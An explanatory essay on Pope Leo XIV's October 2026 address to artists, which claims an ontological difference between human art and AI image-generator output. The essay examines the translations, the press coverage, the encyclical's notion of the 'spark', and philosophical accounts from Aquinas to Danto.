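# Pope Leo XIV on AI-generated art and the spark of humanity

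## What did Pope Leo say on 2 October 2026, and to whom?

On Friday 2 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of artists and curators at the Vatican that human art and the products of machines are different in nature, that algorithms lack "the spark of the human", and that the Church wants to renew its alliance with artists. A shorter version appeared on his X account the same day. He was referring chiefly to image generators, which are AI models that learn from very large collections of existing pictures and then make new ones, usually from a written request. Leo, born Robert Prevost, has led the Catholic Church since 2025 and is the first pope from the United States. Artificial intelligence has been one of the main subjects of his papacy.

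On 2 October 2026, Pope Leo spoke to about thirty people who had contributed to the Vatican's pavilions at the Venice Biennale, an international exhibition where states mount their own shows, or to other Vatican art projects. The estimate of thirty comes from Giuliano's *Does the Church Need Artists?*, an essay that the art platform e-flux published in November 2026. The Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican department that runs the Church's contemporary art program, organized the meeting, which was titled "The Art of Possibility: Weaving Together". Leo received the group in the Consistory Hall, a ceremonial room in the Apostolic Palace.

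### The address in order

Leo XIV (2026), in *To the Artists participating in the Meeting*, began with thanks for that work. He recalled the pavilion in the women's prison on the Venetian island of Giudecca, which his predecessor Francis visited in 2024, and said its purpose was to let the prisoners teach something rather than to bring art into a prison. He then discussed the motto of the 2026 pavilion, "The Ear is the Eye of the Soul", which draws on the medieval abbess Hildegard of Bingen. He said art is "like an antenna" that picks up the great questions of the human heart and makes them audible and visible. He added that authentic art shares the restlessness Saint Augustine described in the heart that searches for truth. For this reason, he said, the Church has never considered art "merely decorative" and treats it as a way of listening to what people long for and what has hurt them.

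About halfway through the speech, Leo turned to technology, starting with search engines. He said they return what already exists and tend to give people what they already want. He named homogenization and noise as great dangers of the age, alongside censorship and imposed silence. He called art "a different kind of 'search engine'", one that works by inquiry rather than indexing. He had not yet mentioned artificial intelligence.

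Leo introduced the subject of AI-generated art by quoting Paul VI, who told artists in 1964, "We need you." He repeated the sentence as his own and added that it is "especially true in this age of artificial intelligence", when people urgently need to tell human art from what machines produce. In the remark that made the news, he said there is "an ontological difference", "even before an aesthetic one", between art and whatever a machine generates "through statistical calculation based on millions of images created by others".

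An ontological difference is a difference in what a thing is, whether or not anyone can perceive it, while an aesthetic difference is in how it looks, sounds or feels to someone. So on Leo's view, two pictures could look the same to every viewer and still be different kinds of thing, if a person painted one and a machine calculated the other. By saying "before", he put the ontological difference first but left room for an aesthetic one as well. He supported the claim very briefly, by pointing to how the machine works and to the spark it lacks. For the spark, he cited his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which credits "authentic culture and art" with preserving it. He quoted the encyclical only for the words about culture and art, and the words about algorithms come from the address itself.

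The passage on AI is three sentences long. Immediately after it, Leo introduced the alliance with the phrase "For all these reasons", which covers his remarks on the prison, listening, search engines and Paul VI as well as AI. He called it "an alliance for safeguarding what is human" and closed by assuring the artists of the Church's esteem and gratitude.

### What he left unsaid

Leo never calls machine output art. In one sentence he contrasts "human art" with what machines produce, which might suggest that another kind of art exists. In the next he contrasts machine output simply with "art". This fairly plainly implies that machine output is not art, but he does not say so explicitly. He also does not discuss artists who use an image generator as one tool among several.

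He also did not condemn any tool, name any company or ask for a ban. His remark about "images created by others" touches on a long-running grievance of illustrators and photographers, whose pictures AI developers have used for training, but he drew no conclusion about consent or payment. He did not ask governments to do anything either, although the encyclical had called for AI to be "regulated in such a way" as to respect human dignity (Scanlon 2026, *Washington Letter*).

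Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit priest and undersecretary of the dicastery that organized the meeting, had already rejected the idea that the Pope's teaching on art is a refusal of AI. In an article about art in the encyclical for the July/August 2026 issue of the magazine Commonweal, he wrote that the point is "not to refuse the machine" but to decide what sort of world people let it build. This is Spadaro's reading and not a papal text, but it fits the Pope's address, which contains no prohibition.

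### The Italian text and the post

The Vatican published the address in several languages, and the English and Italian versions differ in more than one place. The Italian is probably the original. Its closing phrase, "la magnifica umanità", repeats the encyclical's title word for word, a reference lost in the English "grandeur of humanity".

| Passage | English text | Italian text | Literal sense of the Italian |
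|---|---|---|---|
| What algorithms lack | "the spark of the human" | "la scintilla dell'umano" | the spark of the human |
| Purpose of the alliance | "for safeguarding what is human" | "per custodire l'umano" | to guard the human |
| The cultural danger | "homogenization" | "l'appiattimento" | flattening |
| What good art does | "draws our gaze" | "rallenta lo sguardo" | slows the gaze |
| What art is for the Church | "nurtures the fundamental posture of listening" | "un fondamentale luogo di ascolto" | a fundamental place of listening |

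The central claims are the same in translation, but two of the smaller differences change the sense. In *Artisti partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dal Dicastero per la Cultura e l'Educazione*, Leo XIV (2026) warns of flattening, a loss of depth, while the English version refers to works or tastes growing alike. The Spanish versions also differ on this point. InfoVaticana's *El Papa pide una alianza entre la Iglesia y los artistas* (2026) has "aplanamiento", flattening, while El Pregonero's *El arte custodia “la chispa de lo humano”, dice papa León XIV* (2026), a reprint from the Vatican's news service, has "uniformización". The other difference is between art that slows the gaze and art that draws it. Any advertisement can draw the gaze, so the two are nearly opposites.

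A third difference is in what Leo told the artists about themselves. Near the end he quoted his own speech to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. In English he says that nobody can promote culture without "improving the lives of men and women who are engaged in these activities", which sounds like a remark about artists' living conditions. The Italian wording is broader and less practical. There he speaks of promoting "la vita dell'uomo e della donna", the life of man and woman, who are the protagonists of culture.

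The post on X is closer to the Italian in one place and further from both texts in another. Scribner (2026) quotes it in *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"*, a report for the news site Axios. The post's "it is becoming urgent" to distinguish human art from what machines produce translates the Italian "diventa urgente" exactly. But "the spark of the human" has become "the spark of humanity", and the alliance is now "to safeguard our humanity". "Humanity" in English can mean the human race or the quality of being humane, and "our" makes it something shared. The change is slight, and probably an editor's attempt at natural English. It matters mainly because "the spark of humanity" is the phrase that spread. Scribner quotes only the sentences on AI and the alliance, so readers go straight from one to the other without the references to the prison or Paul VI.

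### How much authority the words carry

Catholics give some papal texts more weight than others. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and ranks near the top of the documents in which popes ordinarily teach. Encyclicals do not normally define infallible doctrine, but Catholics are supposed to receive them with serious assent. An address is a speech to a particular audience on a particular occasion. It is also part of a pope's teaching but carries less weight. A dicastery is a department of the Roman Curia, the Church's central administration, and acts on authority that the pope delegates. A post on X has no recognized rank. *Lumen Gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's 1964 document on the Church, advises Catholics to judge how firmly a pope means something by the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats the point and how he words it.

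By that measure, the parts of the argument carry different levels of authority. An encyclical teaches that authentic art preserves a spark. The sentence about an ontological difference comes from a speech to about thirty people, and a Catholic philosopher who disputed it would not be denying a defined doctrine. But the encyclical makes related claims, so the sentence is more than an aside. Commonweal quotes a passage in which Leo writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce".

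### The week before

Leo had talked about AI repeatedly in the days before the meeting. On 25 September he began a visit to France, and in a speech to President Emmanuel Macron and other authorities at the Élysée Palace he gave the warning reported in the title of NPR's *Pope warns a 'paradise of machines' could undermine humanity* (2026). Later that day he spoke at UNESCO. According to *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued there that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means, and that people now judge one another by efficiency. His address to the artists applies much the same contrast to pictures.

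On the flight home on 28 September, he told reporters that people should take seriously experts' concerns that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). US President Donald Trump had called such fears a "hoax" at the United Nations the week before. The next day, as Scanlon reports, Trump met technology executives at the White House and announced voluntary safety standards. So journalists could fit the Pope's 2 October post about algorithms into an existing story about him and AI.

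### Headlines and replies

Much of the English-language press presented the alliance as against AI. According to the Axios headline, Leo called on the Church to "ally with artists against AI", and the page title added that he wanted them to "fight back". Nerozzi (2026) also made AI the alliance's target in the Washington Examiner article *Vatican renewing alliance with 'artists and cultural institutions' against AI*. In *'Algorithms lack the spark of humanity'*, the technology site Tom's Guide wrote of an "anti-AI stance", put "art" in scare quotes, and called the Pope's choices on AI "strong, welcome".

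These headlines simplify the address more than they invent. Safeguarding something implies a threat, and AI is the last threat Leo mentions before he proposes the alliance. Still, he doesn't say "against AI" in any version, and the phrase defines the alliance by what it opposes instead of its purpose. Scribner's text is more careful than its headline, describing an alliance to protect human creativity and noting that the Pope has acknowledged AI's potential benefits.

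*Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI* (Lee, 2026), published in the art magazine Hyperallergic, draws on the full speech. It connects the address to the Venice pavilion, which the musician Patti Smith had opened in May with a sound installation, and supplies context that the technology press lacked. But Lee makes a different slip by writing of "censorship and homogenization under AI". Leo attributed those dangers to an age of "technology and consumerism", in a paragraph about search engines.

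Catholic outlets mostly led with the artists. Catholic Culture's headline about Pope Leo includes "In the AI age, the Church needs artists". InfoVaticana kept the Pope's own wording, "para custodiar lo humano" (to safeguard what is human). The Vatican News report in El Pregonero opens by describing art as "a form of cultural and spiritual regeneration" and first mentions algorithms in its third paragraph.

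Public replies from named people are hard to find, including any from AI developers or philosophers to the ontological claim itself. Scribner and Catholic Culture quote only the Pope. Scribner comes closest to including an AI developer's view by noting that The New York Times had just reported on efforts by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to consult religious scholars about its model's morals.

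In the most substantial response from the art world, an essay, Giuliano expresses more doubt about the Church than about the machines. He points out that Paul VI, in the homily Leo quoted, was uneasy about artistic forms that seemed to threaten the integrity of the human, "of which the Church considered itself the guardian". Paul VI was inviting artists to renew the language of faith, but not necessarily to challenge its picture of humanity. The same doubt applies to Leo's alliance, since an artist who joins it to safeguard "what is human" may want to know who decides what that is.

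## What is the spark that algorithms are said to lack?

Leo did not define the spark when he spoke to the artists, but cited paragraph 122 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. The word appears there in a discussion of human limits, and it has more to do with noticing injustice than with making pictures.

### Limits and the sense of injustice

In the Italian text of the address, Leo XIV links the quotation to a part of the encyclical labeled "Il limite" ("the limit"). It starts at paragraph 118, where Leo complains that people now treat illness, old age, suffering and vulnerability mainly as defects to correct. The poet Andrew Calis quotes the passage in *Making All Things New*, his Dappled Things essay on the encyclical and the arts. Against this view of limits, Leo writes that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". He doesn't praise suffering for its own sake, and he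 says in the same paragraph that it is right to relieve it. He is arguing here more against transhumanism, the hope of using technology to free people from weakness, aging and perhaps death, than against image generators.

Leo's reason, given in paragraph 122, is that finitude, the condition of being limited and mortal, "does not diminish us but opens us" to God and to other people, provided we accept it. He argues that people who have known vulnerability and failure can sense that they belong to one family with strangers and see injustice as a scandal rather than as the way things are. "This spark" refers to that ability. It is primarily a moral capacity rather than a creative one, and someone could have it without ever making anything.

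Leo brings in art only after this. He writes that authentic culture and art "preserve this spark, resisting the normalization of evil", meaning that they stop people from getting used to cruelty. When he quoted the sentence to the artists, he left out its last five words. Without them, a listener in the Consistory Hall could easily have taken the spark for talent or imagination. In paragraph 123 he turns directly to moral progress, including the Church's late condemnation of slavery, and writes that "the desire for good took concrete shape" in laws and institutions.

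Christian writers have long used the word in a similar way. The Italian *scintilla* is also Latin for "spark". In the early fifth century, Saint Jerome wrote of a *scintilla conscientiae*, a spark of conscience that even Cain kept after killing his brother. Medieval theologians built much of their theory of conscience on that phrase. Leo may or may not have had Jerome's phrase in mind.

He names three works that "have taken on an almost prophetic significance". Prophets in the Bible confront people with what they are doing wrong more than they predict the future.

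- Beethoven's Ninth Symphony (1824) ends with a chorus singing Friedrich Schiller's poem about all people becoming brothers. Leo hears in it "a desire for unity".
- Picasso painted *Guernica* in 1937, after German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of that name. For Leo it is "a denunciation of dehumanization".
- *Schindler's List* tells of a German businessman who saved more than a thousand Jews from the Nazis. Leo calls it "a call not to consign the past to oblivion".

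Harris (2026), in *A modern Tower of Babel?*, a report for The Art Newspaper, takes the last work, *Schindler's List*, to be Thomas Keneally's novel, while Spadaro, the Jesuit from the Vatican's culture dicastery, takes it to be Steven Spielberg's film. Leo more likely means the film, since Keneally first published his book as *Schindler's Ark*. Either way, Leo's choices closely fit the moral sense of "spark". The symphony stands for fraternity and the other two works for injustice that people must not forget. He doesn't praise any of them for skill or novelty.

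A work cannot guard anyone's conscience by itself, though. Wilhelm Furtwängler conducted Beethoven's Ninth in Berlin in April 1942 to mark Hitler's birthday, with no visible effect on the regime. Leo's wording is consistent with this. He writes that the works "have taken on" their significance, which suggests that audiences supplied some of it. He also writes that the symphony "can be seen as" a desire for unity.

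### From the encyclical to the address

In his address, Leo put a new sentence about algorithms before the quotation, which changed what "this spark" refers to. It now means "the spark of the human", which could be almost anything that people have and machines don't. The English version joins the two sentences with "whereas", while the Italian puts them side by side, so its contrast is a little softer. The Italian also makes it clearer why Leo moves so quickly from the spark to the alliance. He uses one verb, *custodire* (to guard or keep), both for what art does with the spark and for what the alliance is to do for the human, while the English version uses "preserve" and "safeguarding".

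The larger change is that the encyclical distinguishes authentic human art from other human art, while the address distinguishes humans from machines. In paragraph 122 Leo credits only *authentic* culture and art with preserving the spark, and the Italian makes the condition more explicit with "quando sono autentiche" ("when they are authentic"). A well-made propaganda film presumably fails that test, although people made it. To get from the first distinction to the second, Leo needs a reason to think that no machine has the moral sense he described.

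In paragraph 99, Leo comes close to defining the spark. He writes that AI systems have no experiences, body or moral conscience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships. They can imitate empathy, but they do not understand what they produce. He grants that their learning can be "very effective", but calls it "a form of statistical adaptation based on data and feedback" that involves no inner growth. People, by contrast, grow "through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity".

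Taken together, the two paragraphs imply that AI systems lack the spark because it comes from living with vulnerability and failure, and these systems do not live through anything. This is the better supported half of what Leo told the artists, at least for systems as he describes them. Whether they must always lack the spark is a separate question.

Failure and vulnerability can open people to the claims of others, but the argument still does not show that nothing else could. Near the end of the encyclical, in paragraph 233, Leo denies that any computational system can create "a conscience that discerns good from evil". He asserts this without supporting it, so a reader who doubted the argument at paragraph 99 has no new reason to accept it.

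Paragraph 99 gives less support to the other half of the argument, from the algorithm to the picture, because Leo is writing there about systems, not works. A paintbrush has no conscience either, so an algorithm's lack of one matters only if the machine has taken the artist's place. Leo seems to assume it has when he speaks of what a machine can "generate". A picture can also have a moral effect without a morally sensitive maker. Security camera footage that nobody composed can make viewers see an injustice as a scandal. If preserving the spark just means keeping it alive in the audience, machine output might sometimes do it. Leo therefore needs the further idea that art carries something of the person who made it.

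Calis notes that the remark about not understanding what one produces could be mistaken for a criticism of artists, "who rarely fully understand their own work". Poets, for example, often say that a poem went somewhere they had not planned. Calis answers that people have the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective to find meaning in the search, and that even someone who never grows morally is capable of doing so.

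This repair is reasonable because it shifts the test from what an artist understands to what an artist could come to understand. It also deals with the propaganda film, because the director neglected a capacity that an algorithm never had. But the difference now lies in the maker's capacities, which need not show in any particular work. Leo could accept that, since he put the ontological difference before the aesthetic one.

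### John Paul II's divine spark

An earlier pope, John Paul II (1999), wrote about a different spark, the artist's gift, in *Letter of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to Artists*. He wrote that God passes on to the human artist "a spark of his own surpassing wisdom", and so invites the artist to share in his creative power. Later in the letter, he called the artistic vocation itself a "divine spark" and wrote that those who perceive it in themselves feel obliged to develop it for the good of others. John Paul, who had acted and written plays before he became a priest, addressed artists as people whose experience he partly shared.

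John Paul also limited the claim by distinguishing a creator from a craftsman, which he illustrated with two words from his native Polish, *stwórca* and *twórca*, that differ by one letter. Only God is a creator in the strict sense, because only God brings something into being out of nothing. A human artist is a craftsman, who "uses something that already exists, to which he gives form and meaning". To stress this difference, he quoted the fifteenth-century cardinal Nicholas of Cusa, who held that God is the essential art and that human art only receives a share of it.

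Leo told the artists that machines work from "millions of images created by others", as if that counted against them. But by John Paul's account, people normally work from what already exists too, as a painter who has spent years in museums does. Leo could instead draw on the letter's word "meaning". If AI systems do not understand what they produce, as he writes in paragraph 99, they may give form to their material without giving it meaning, even if viewers then find some there.

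The two popes also differ, at least in emphasis, on how the spark relates to morality. John Paul II separated the artist's ability from the artist's goodness, writing that being able to produce fine objects "says nothing as yet of his moral character". A footnote gives the scholastic distinction between prudence, which is right judgment about how to act, and art, which is right judgment about how to make things. On this view, a very cruel person could have a great deal of the spark. That is hard to imagine in Leo's paragraph 122, where the spark is the ability to recognize cruelty. John Paul also treats the spark as a particular vocation, saying that not everyone is called to be an artist in the specific sense, while Leo's spark is open to anyone who has ever failed.

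But John Paul then connected what he had separated. He wrote that an artist's work becomes "a unique disclosure of their own being", and that works of art "speak of their authors" and let us know their inner life. Leo did not cite the letter in his address, but it would strengthen his argument by supplying an idea it lacks. If a work of art discloses a person, a system with no inner life has nothing to disclose, however good the picture.

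A Catholic can accept both accounts, since someone made in God's image may receive both talent and conscience from God. A reader without religious belief can accept most of what Leo writes about failure and injustice, but can keep only the talent from John Paul's account, because John Paul defines the spark as a gift from God.

### An exposed body and a history

In his Commonweal essay, Spadaro starts from the maker's life. He writes that a work of art carries "a biography, a desire, a wound", and that a machine has no wounds. He argues that Leo's three examples are prophetic only because the person who makes such works has "an exposed body and a history", and he describes Beethoven's Ninth as a deaf man's hymn to joy. Work generated by an algorithm, he writes, "answers to no one, risks nothing, loses nothing". He adds that a machine cannot know what it is to receive time as a gift, because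 it does not die.

Spadaro (2026) returned to the body in *Magnifica e ferita*, a lecture he published in note form in November. He calls the encyclical a document on algorithms that culminates in the flesh, referring to paragraph 231, on the Incarnation, the Christian belief that God became a human being. The lecture opens with Francis of Assisi, who in December 1223 asked a man at Greccio, in central Italy, to prepare a manger with hay, an ox and a donkey. Spadaro says Francis already had faith and theology but lacked something to see and touch, in a place he shared with other people.

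This reading draws on both paragraphs, and it explains better than an appeal to talent does why a machine would lack the spark. However, it doesn't fit some of the examples if a "wound" means something the artist personally suffered. Beethoven was deaf, but Picasso was in Paris when the bombs fell on Guernica, Spielberg was born in 1946, after the Holocaust, and Keneally was a child in Australia while it happened. These three drew on other people's suffering. For the reading to fit their works, "exposed" has to mean something like "able to be hurt, and therefore able to recognize hurt in others". That is also closer to paragraph 122, where knowing one's own weakness matters because of what it lets one see in someone else.

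Ornament is a harder case. The maker of a tiled wall or a woven border may be content, and the work seldom resists the normalization of evil. Spadaro could reply that he requires an exposed body only for *prophetic* art, which is true of that sentence. But he attaches the biography and the wound to works of art in general, which claims too much. The address doesn't help, since Leo XIV tied authentic art to restlessness and denied that the Church sees art as mere decoration. That leaves the status of decorative tiles unclear, though they cover many church walls.

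A milder version of the idea does cover ornament. Spadaro also writes that creation needs the resistance of the medium, as when a line of verse comes out of a struggle with the limits of language. John Paul thought that all artists know the gap between what they make and the perfection they had glimpsed. A weaver who unpicks a bad row has met a limit of that kind. But unpicking a row is very different from seeing injustice as a scandal, so if the spark is this modest, it loses most of the moral weight that Leo gave it.

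Comedy fits better than one might expect, because it depends on human limits. People fall over, forget names and misjudge their own importance. The incapacity and old age that Leo lists in paragraph 118 have been comic subjects since antiquity, and good comedy about them tends to leave an audience feeling that everyone is in the same position, which is a kind of fraternity. None of this requires the comedian to be unhappy. Leo mentions joy as well as pain among the things that AI does not feel, and Spadaro's emphasis on wounds leaves out the joy. Saying that art comes from someone to whom both good and bad things happen would be less striking than Spadaro's sentence, but it would be true of more art.

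### Originality, and the best reading

Many people probably take "spark of humanity" to mean originality. In ordinary English, a creative spark is the ability to come up with something new, and Leo's complaints about search engines, homogenization and the reuse of other people's pictures somewhat support that reading. John Paul, too, wrote of the "original contribution" that artists make to culture.

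Still, originality has the weakest support of the four candidates. Leo doesn't mention it in the sentence about the spark, and his examples would be odd choices to illustrate it. The Ninth sets a poem that was already decades old, and *Schindler's List* retells real events. He values them for what they make people remember or hope for. Resting the case on originality would also be risky because it is a property of the result. A critic could compare a surprising machine-made picture with a routine human one and conclude that the machine had more of the spark.

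The texts best support reading the spark as a moral capacity rooted in lived experience. Paragraph 122 describes this capacity, and paragraph 99 explains why AI systems, which on Leo's account have no experiences, would not have it. John Paul meant the spark as a divine gift. Leo surely believes in that gift, but neither his address nor the passage he quotes depends on it. In his opening remarks about the women's prison in Venice, Leo made a point similar to paragraph 122's, telling the artists that a person is worthy "simply by virtue of existing" and is always greater than "his or her fragility and mistakes".

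On this reading, the spark belongs first to people, artists or not, and only some of what they make preserves it. Leo can therefore say with some consistency that algorithms lack it. But he can't use the spark alone to separate art from machine output, because a cynical advertisement painted by hand may not preserve it either. He also needs a claim about what kind of thing a work of art is, and whether its nature depends on who or what made it.

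## What does it mean to call the difference ontological?

When Leo XIV told the artists that the difference between art and machine output is ontological, he was sorting by kind, as a bank clerk does with a perfect counterfeit. The note may pass every test of paper and ink, but it still isn't money, because no central bank issued it. (Martin Heidegger used the phrase "ontological difference" for something else, the difference between being and the things that have it. Nothing in the address suggests that Leo meant that.)

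Two things can differ in kind without differing in worth. Frost on a window is not art, but people don't value it less for that. So a critic can't refute Leo just by producing a beautiful example of machine output.

### The argument in steps

Leo gave the artists a conclusion and part of a reason. In full, his argument probably runs like this:

1. What a work is depends on how it came to be, and not only on how it looks.
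2. Art comes from a person's act.
3. Machine output comes from calculation, and not from a person's act.
4. So art and machine output are different kinds of thing, even when they look the same.

Leo states the conclusion outright. His phrase "statistical calculation" covers most of the claim about machines, though he doesn't add that no person's act lies behind the result. He only implies that art comes from a person, by contrasting "human art" with what machines produce. He never says that a work's origin determines what it is, so a sympathetic reader has to supply that premise. Without it, human art and machine output could have different origins and still be the same kind of thing.

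Many things are what they are however they were made. A diamond grown in a laboratory, for example, is still a diamond. But some things are defined partly by their origin. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in the 1980s that a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical burn from a lamp isn't sunburn. Much of the disagreement about Leo's claim is over whether art is also defined partly by its origin.

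Suppose a woman who survived the bombing of her town paints its main street from memory. She shows a church that has lost its tower, an overturned pram, and windows with nobody in them. Someone in another country types "a bombed town, oil painting" into an image generator, accepts the first result, and has a machine print it in real paint. (People who work much harder than this with an image generator are a different case.) By coincidence, the two pictures are so alike that no viewer or laboratory can tell them apart. On Leo's view, they are still different kinds of thing. If he is right, something other than its appearance makes the survivor's picture what it is.

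### Aquinas on the idea in the maker's mind

Catholic philosophy has an old account of what that something might be, from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar whom Leo XIII recommended in 1879 as the model for Catholic philosophers. Leo XIV doesn't cite Aquinas to the artists, and as a member of the Augustinian order he turns more readily to Augustine, so Aquinas is only background to the argument.

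In *God's Ideas*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that when something comes about other than by chance, a likeness of it must already exist in whatever produces it. This can happen in two ways. Fire produces fire by its nature, without understanding anything, whereas a builder first has a house in mind and means the building to match. Aquinas calls the likeness in the builder's mind an idea.

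Aquinas applies this to the house itself in *Truth*, the next question of the same work. The house depends on the builder's mind for its existence, while its relation to anyone who looks at it is incidental. Aquinas holds that people should judge a thing by the relation it depends on, so a "true house" is one that matches what the builder had in mind. This is very close to the premise Leo left out, that what a made thing is depends on the mind it came from, regardless of what later viewers can detect.

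If the survivor accidentally makes the church too wide, her picture contains a mistake, even if it looks better that way. The church in the generated picture is just as wide, but its width isn't a mistake, because nobody had a church in mind for it to match. The person at the keyboard had asked only for a bombed town. So the pictures differ in whether they contain a mistake, even though they look identical.

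It is less clear where Aquinas would put the generator itself. Its results are not pure chance, since a request for a town reliably produces a town. It seems closer to the fire, because likeness passes from many pictures to a new one without anybody understanding it on the way. An engineer might object that a trained model contains far more structure than a flame, and that this structure could count as the likeness in the maker's mind. But in *God's Ideas* Aquinas asks for more than an inner pattern. He distinguishes a craftsman who understands a house from one who also understands that he is thinking of a house, and says that only the second grasps an idea.

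Aquinas also argued that results that look intelligent are not evidence of a mind in the thing that produces them, and he applied this to machines. In *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, he considers a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads, sniffs at two of the roads and then runs down the remaining one without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. He replies that an arrow also flies straight at its target as if it had reason, when the reason is the archer's, and that the same is true of "clocks and all engines put together by the art of man".

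This both helps and hurts Leo's case. If the order in a machine's movements comes from human reason, then human reason is also behind the generated picture, through the engineers and perhaps everyone whose pictures were used in training. Leo himself spoke of "images created by others". On this account, machine output looks more like indirect human work than something without a human origin. Leo's defender can answer that an archer aims at a particular target, whereas none of those engineers or painters aimed at this particular picture. That seems right, but then the argument depends on someone having had the individual work in mind, not just on people having contributed to it.

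One of Aquinas's tests for choice doesn't work very well on image generators. He took the fact that all animals of one kind "invariably act in the same way" as a sign that they do not choose. An image generator gives a different picture each time someone repeats a request. This doesn't show that it chooses, since a random starting point would explain the variety equally well, but Aquinas's reason for denying that animals choose doesn't apply to it.

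In *Whether the intellectual habit, art, is a virtue*, Aquinas defines art as "the right reason about certain works to be made", which makes it primarily a skill in the maker's mind rather than a class of objects. The definition covers shipbuilding and cookery as well as painting, because medieval writers had no separate category of fine art. If a machine has no reason, it cannot have art in this sense, and Leo's premise that art comes from a person follows.

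But in the same passage Aquinas says that a craftsman earns praise by how good the work is, whatever his will was in making it. Whether he is joyful or angry matters no more than it would for someone proving a theorem. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the spark, as a moral capacity, explains why human art is better. The survivor's grief would not make her a better painter, and if the two pictures are identical, they are equally good as pictures. Aquinas does add that a craftsman needs a good will to use his art well, since justice inclines him to do the work faithfully, but this concerns his conduct more than the picture. Aquinas therefore gives Leo good support for a difference in kind but hardly any for a difference in merit.

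### From Maritain to the museum directors

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain applied this medieval theory to modern art. In *Art and Scholasticism*, first published in 1920, he kept the idea that art is a matter of making, so that wherever there is art there is "some work to be made". His idea of a "work" included even an argument that a logician constructs entirely in the mind. Front Porch Republic's *Jacques Maritain on Art and Work* (2009) quotes him describing artistic work as "the properly human work", in contrast to "the work of a beast or the work of a machine".

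Leo said nearly the same thing a century later. But the machines of 1920 were looms and presses, and Maritain was worried about human labor becoming "inhuman or sub-human", not about machines that paint. His contrast also follows from his definition of art as a quality of a human mind. By that definition, animals and machines don't have it, and nothing they produce could show otherwise. Leo may well have absorbed some of this indirectly. Paul VI, whom he quoted to the artists, greatly admired Maritain and in 1965 handed him the Second Vatican Council's message to intellectuals.

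Leo said more about what art is on 10 October, eight days after he met the artists, when he received the Bizot Group, a club of directors of large museums. *Pope Leo XIV addresses international museum directors at the Vatican* (Harris, 2026) lists the heads of New York's Metropolitan Museum and London's Victoria and Albert among those present. The directors had chosen materiality as the theme of their meeting, and Leo spoke about matter as a gift, as something people can shape and as a form of memory. He did not mention artificial intelligence.

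He did offer something like a definition of art. Catholic Culture's *Art is an imitation of God’s work, Pope tells museum directors* gives it in English as a "creative process" in which people imitate what God does, by shaping matter and giving it "a transcendent meaning". This supplies the premise that art comes from a person's act, which he had only implied to the artists. He also said that an artist can shape matter to express an intuition and give "body or sound to emotions, dreams and words". In the English text, matter takes shape "according to the artist's ideas". The Italian in Leo XIV (2026), *Partecipanti al Meeting dei Direttori dei Musei di tutto il mondo*, uses the singular, "secondo l'idea dell'artista", which is closer to Aquinas's builder with one house in mind.

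The comparison with God fits the same scheme. Aquinas held that God made the world by understanding it first, and concluded that God must have had an idea of it. Someone who makes a thing from an idea therefore does on a small scale what God did. A reader who doesn't believe in God can keep the part about ideas and drop the part about imitation. The argument about kinds still holds fairly well, but the reader loses a reason to think that this difference matters more than all the other differences between pictures.

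Matter itself cannot explain much of the difference. The generated picture in the example hangs on the wall in real paint, while a human illustrator who draws on a tablet may never use paint. It would be odd if Leo meant to exclude the illustrator, and he probably didn't, since he mentions sound and words.

He also told the directors that the Church has understood art as a way of proclaiming the Gospel through beauty. Harris reports that Tristram Hunt, director of the Victoria and Albert, found this "refreshingly confident". Leo's statement is better read as what the Church hopes art will do, because it can't be part of the definition either. His own encyclical praises *Guernica*, the work of a Communist with no religious belief.

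### Philosophers who agree without the theology

Immanuel Kant reached a similar position in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He reserved the word "art" for production through freedom, that is, by a will that acts on reasons. He wrote that people call a honeycomb a work of art only by analogy, and take it back when they remember that bees do not think about what they are building. The survivor's picture is art by this standard, because she could have put figures in the windows and had reasons for leaving them empty. The generator could also have produced a picture with figures, but not because it saw a reason to.

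Another of Kant's examples is more popular but less useful. An innkeeper has no nightingale to entertain his guests, so he hides a boy in the bushes to imitate one on a reed. The guests are delighted until they discover the trick, and then they can't bear to listen. The sound has not changed, which shows that people can care a great deal about where a thing comes from. But these guests wanted a bird and got a human imitator. Kant was explaining why people take a special interest in the beauty of nature, an interest he distinguished from the judgment that something is beautiful. Leo's defenders can use the example to show that origins matter to people, but not to support a preference for human origins.

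The American philosopher Arthur Danto dealt most directly with things that look the same. *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) opens with an imagined exhibition of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a portrait of the philosopher Kierkegaard's mood. Others are a Moscow landscape called *Red Square*, an abstract painting with the same title, and a still life of a red tablecloth. The last two objects are a canvas that the Venetian painter Giorgione prepared with red paint but died before using, and something that somebody has simply painted red. Danto does not count these two as works of art, though no one could pick them out by looking.

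If Danto is right, the resemblance between the survivor's picture and the generated one is no objection to Leo's view. Danto's own explanation is that a work of art is about something and presents it in a certain way, and that viewers need some knowledge of its background to see how. The survivor's picture is about one street, while the generated one is about no particular street and may not be about anything. Hilary Putnam made a related point in the same year by imagining an ant that happens to trace a perfect caricature of Winston Churchill as it crawls across sand. The ant has never seen Churchill, and Putnam denied that it had drawn a picture of him.

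Danto's view supports Leo's only in part, however. He developed it in response to Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* (1964), plywood copies of supermarket cartons that Warhol's assistants silkscreened much as a factory would. Danto cared about what the boxes meant in the art of their time, not whose hand had produced the surface. An artist could presumably give the generated picture that kind of meaning by exhibiting it to make a point about war photography.

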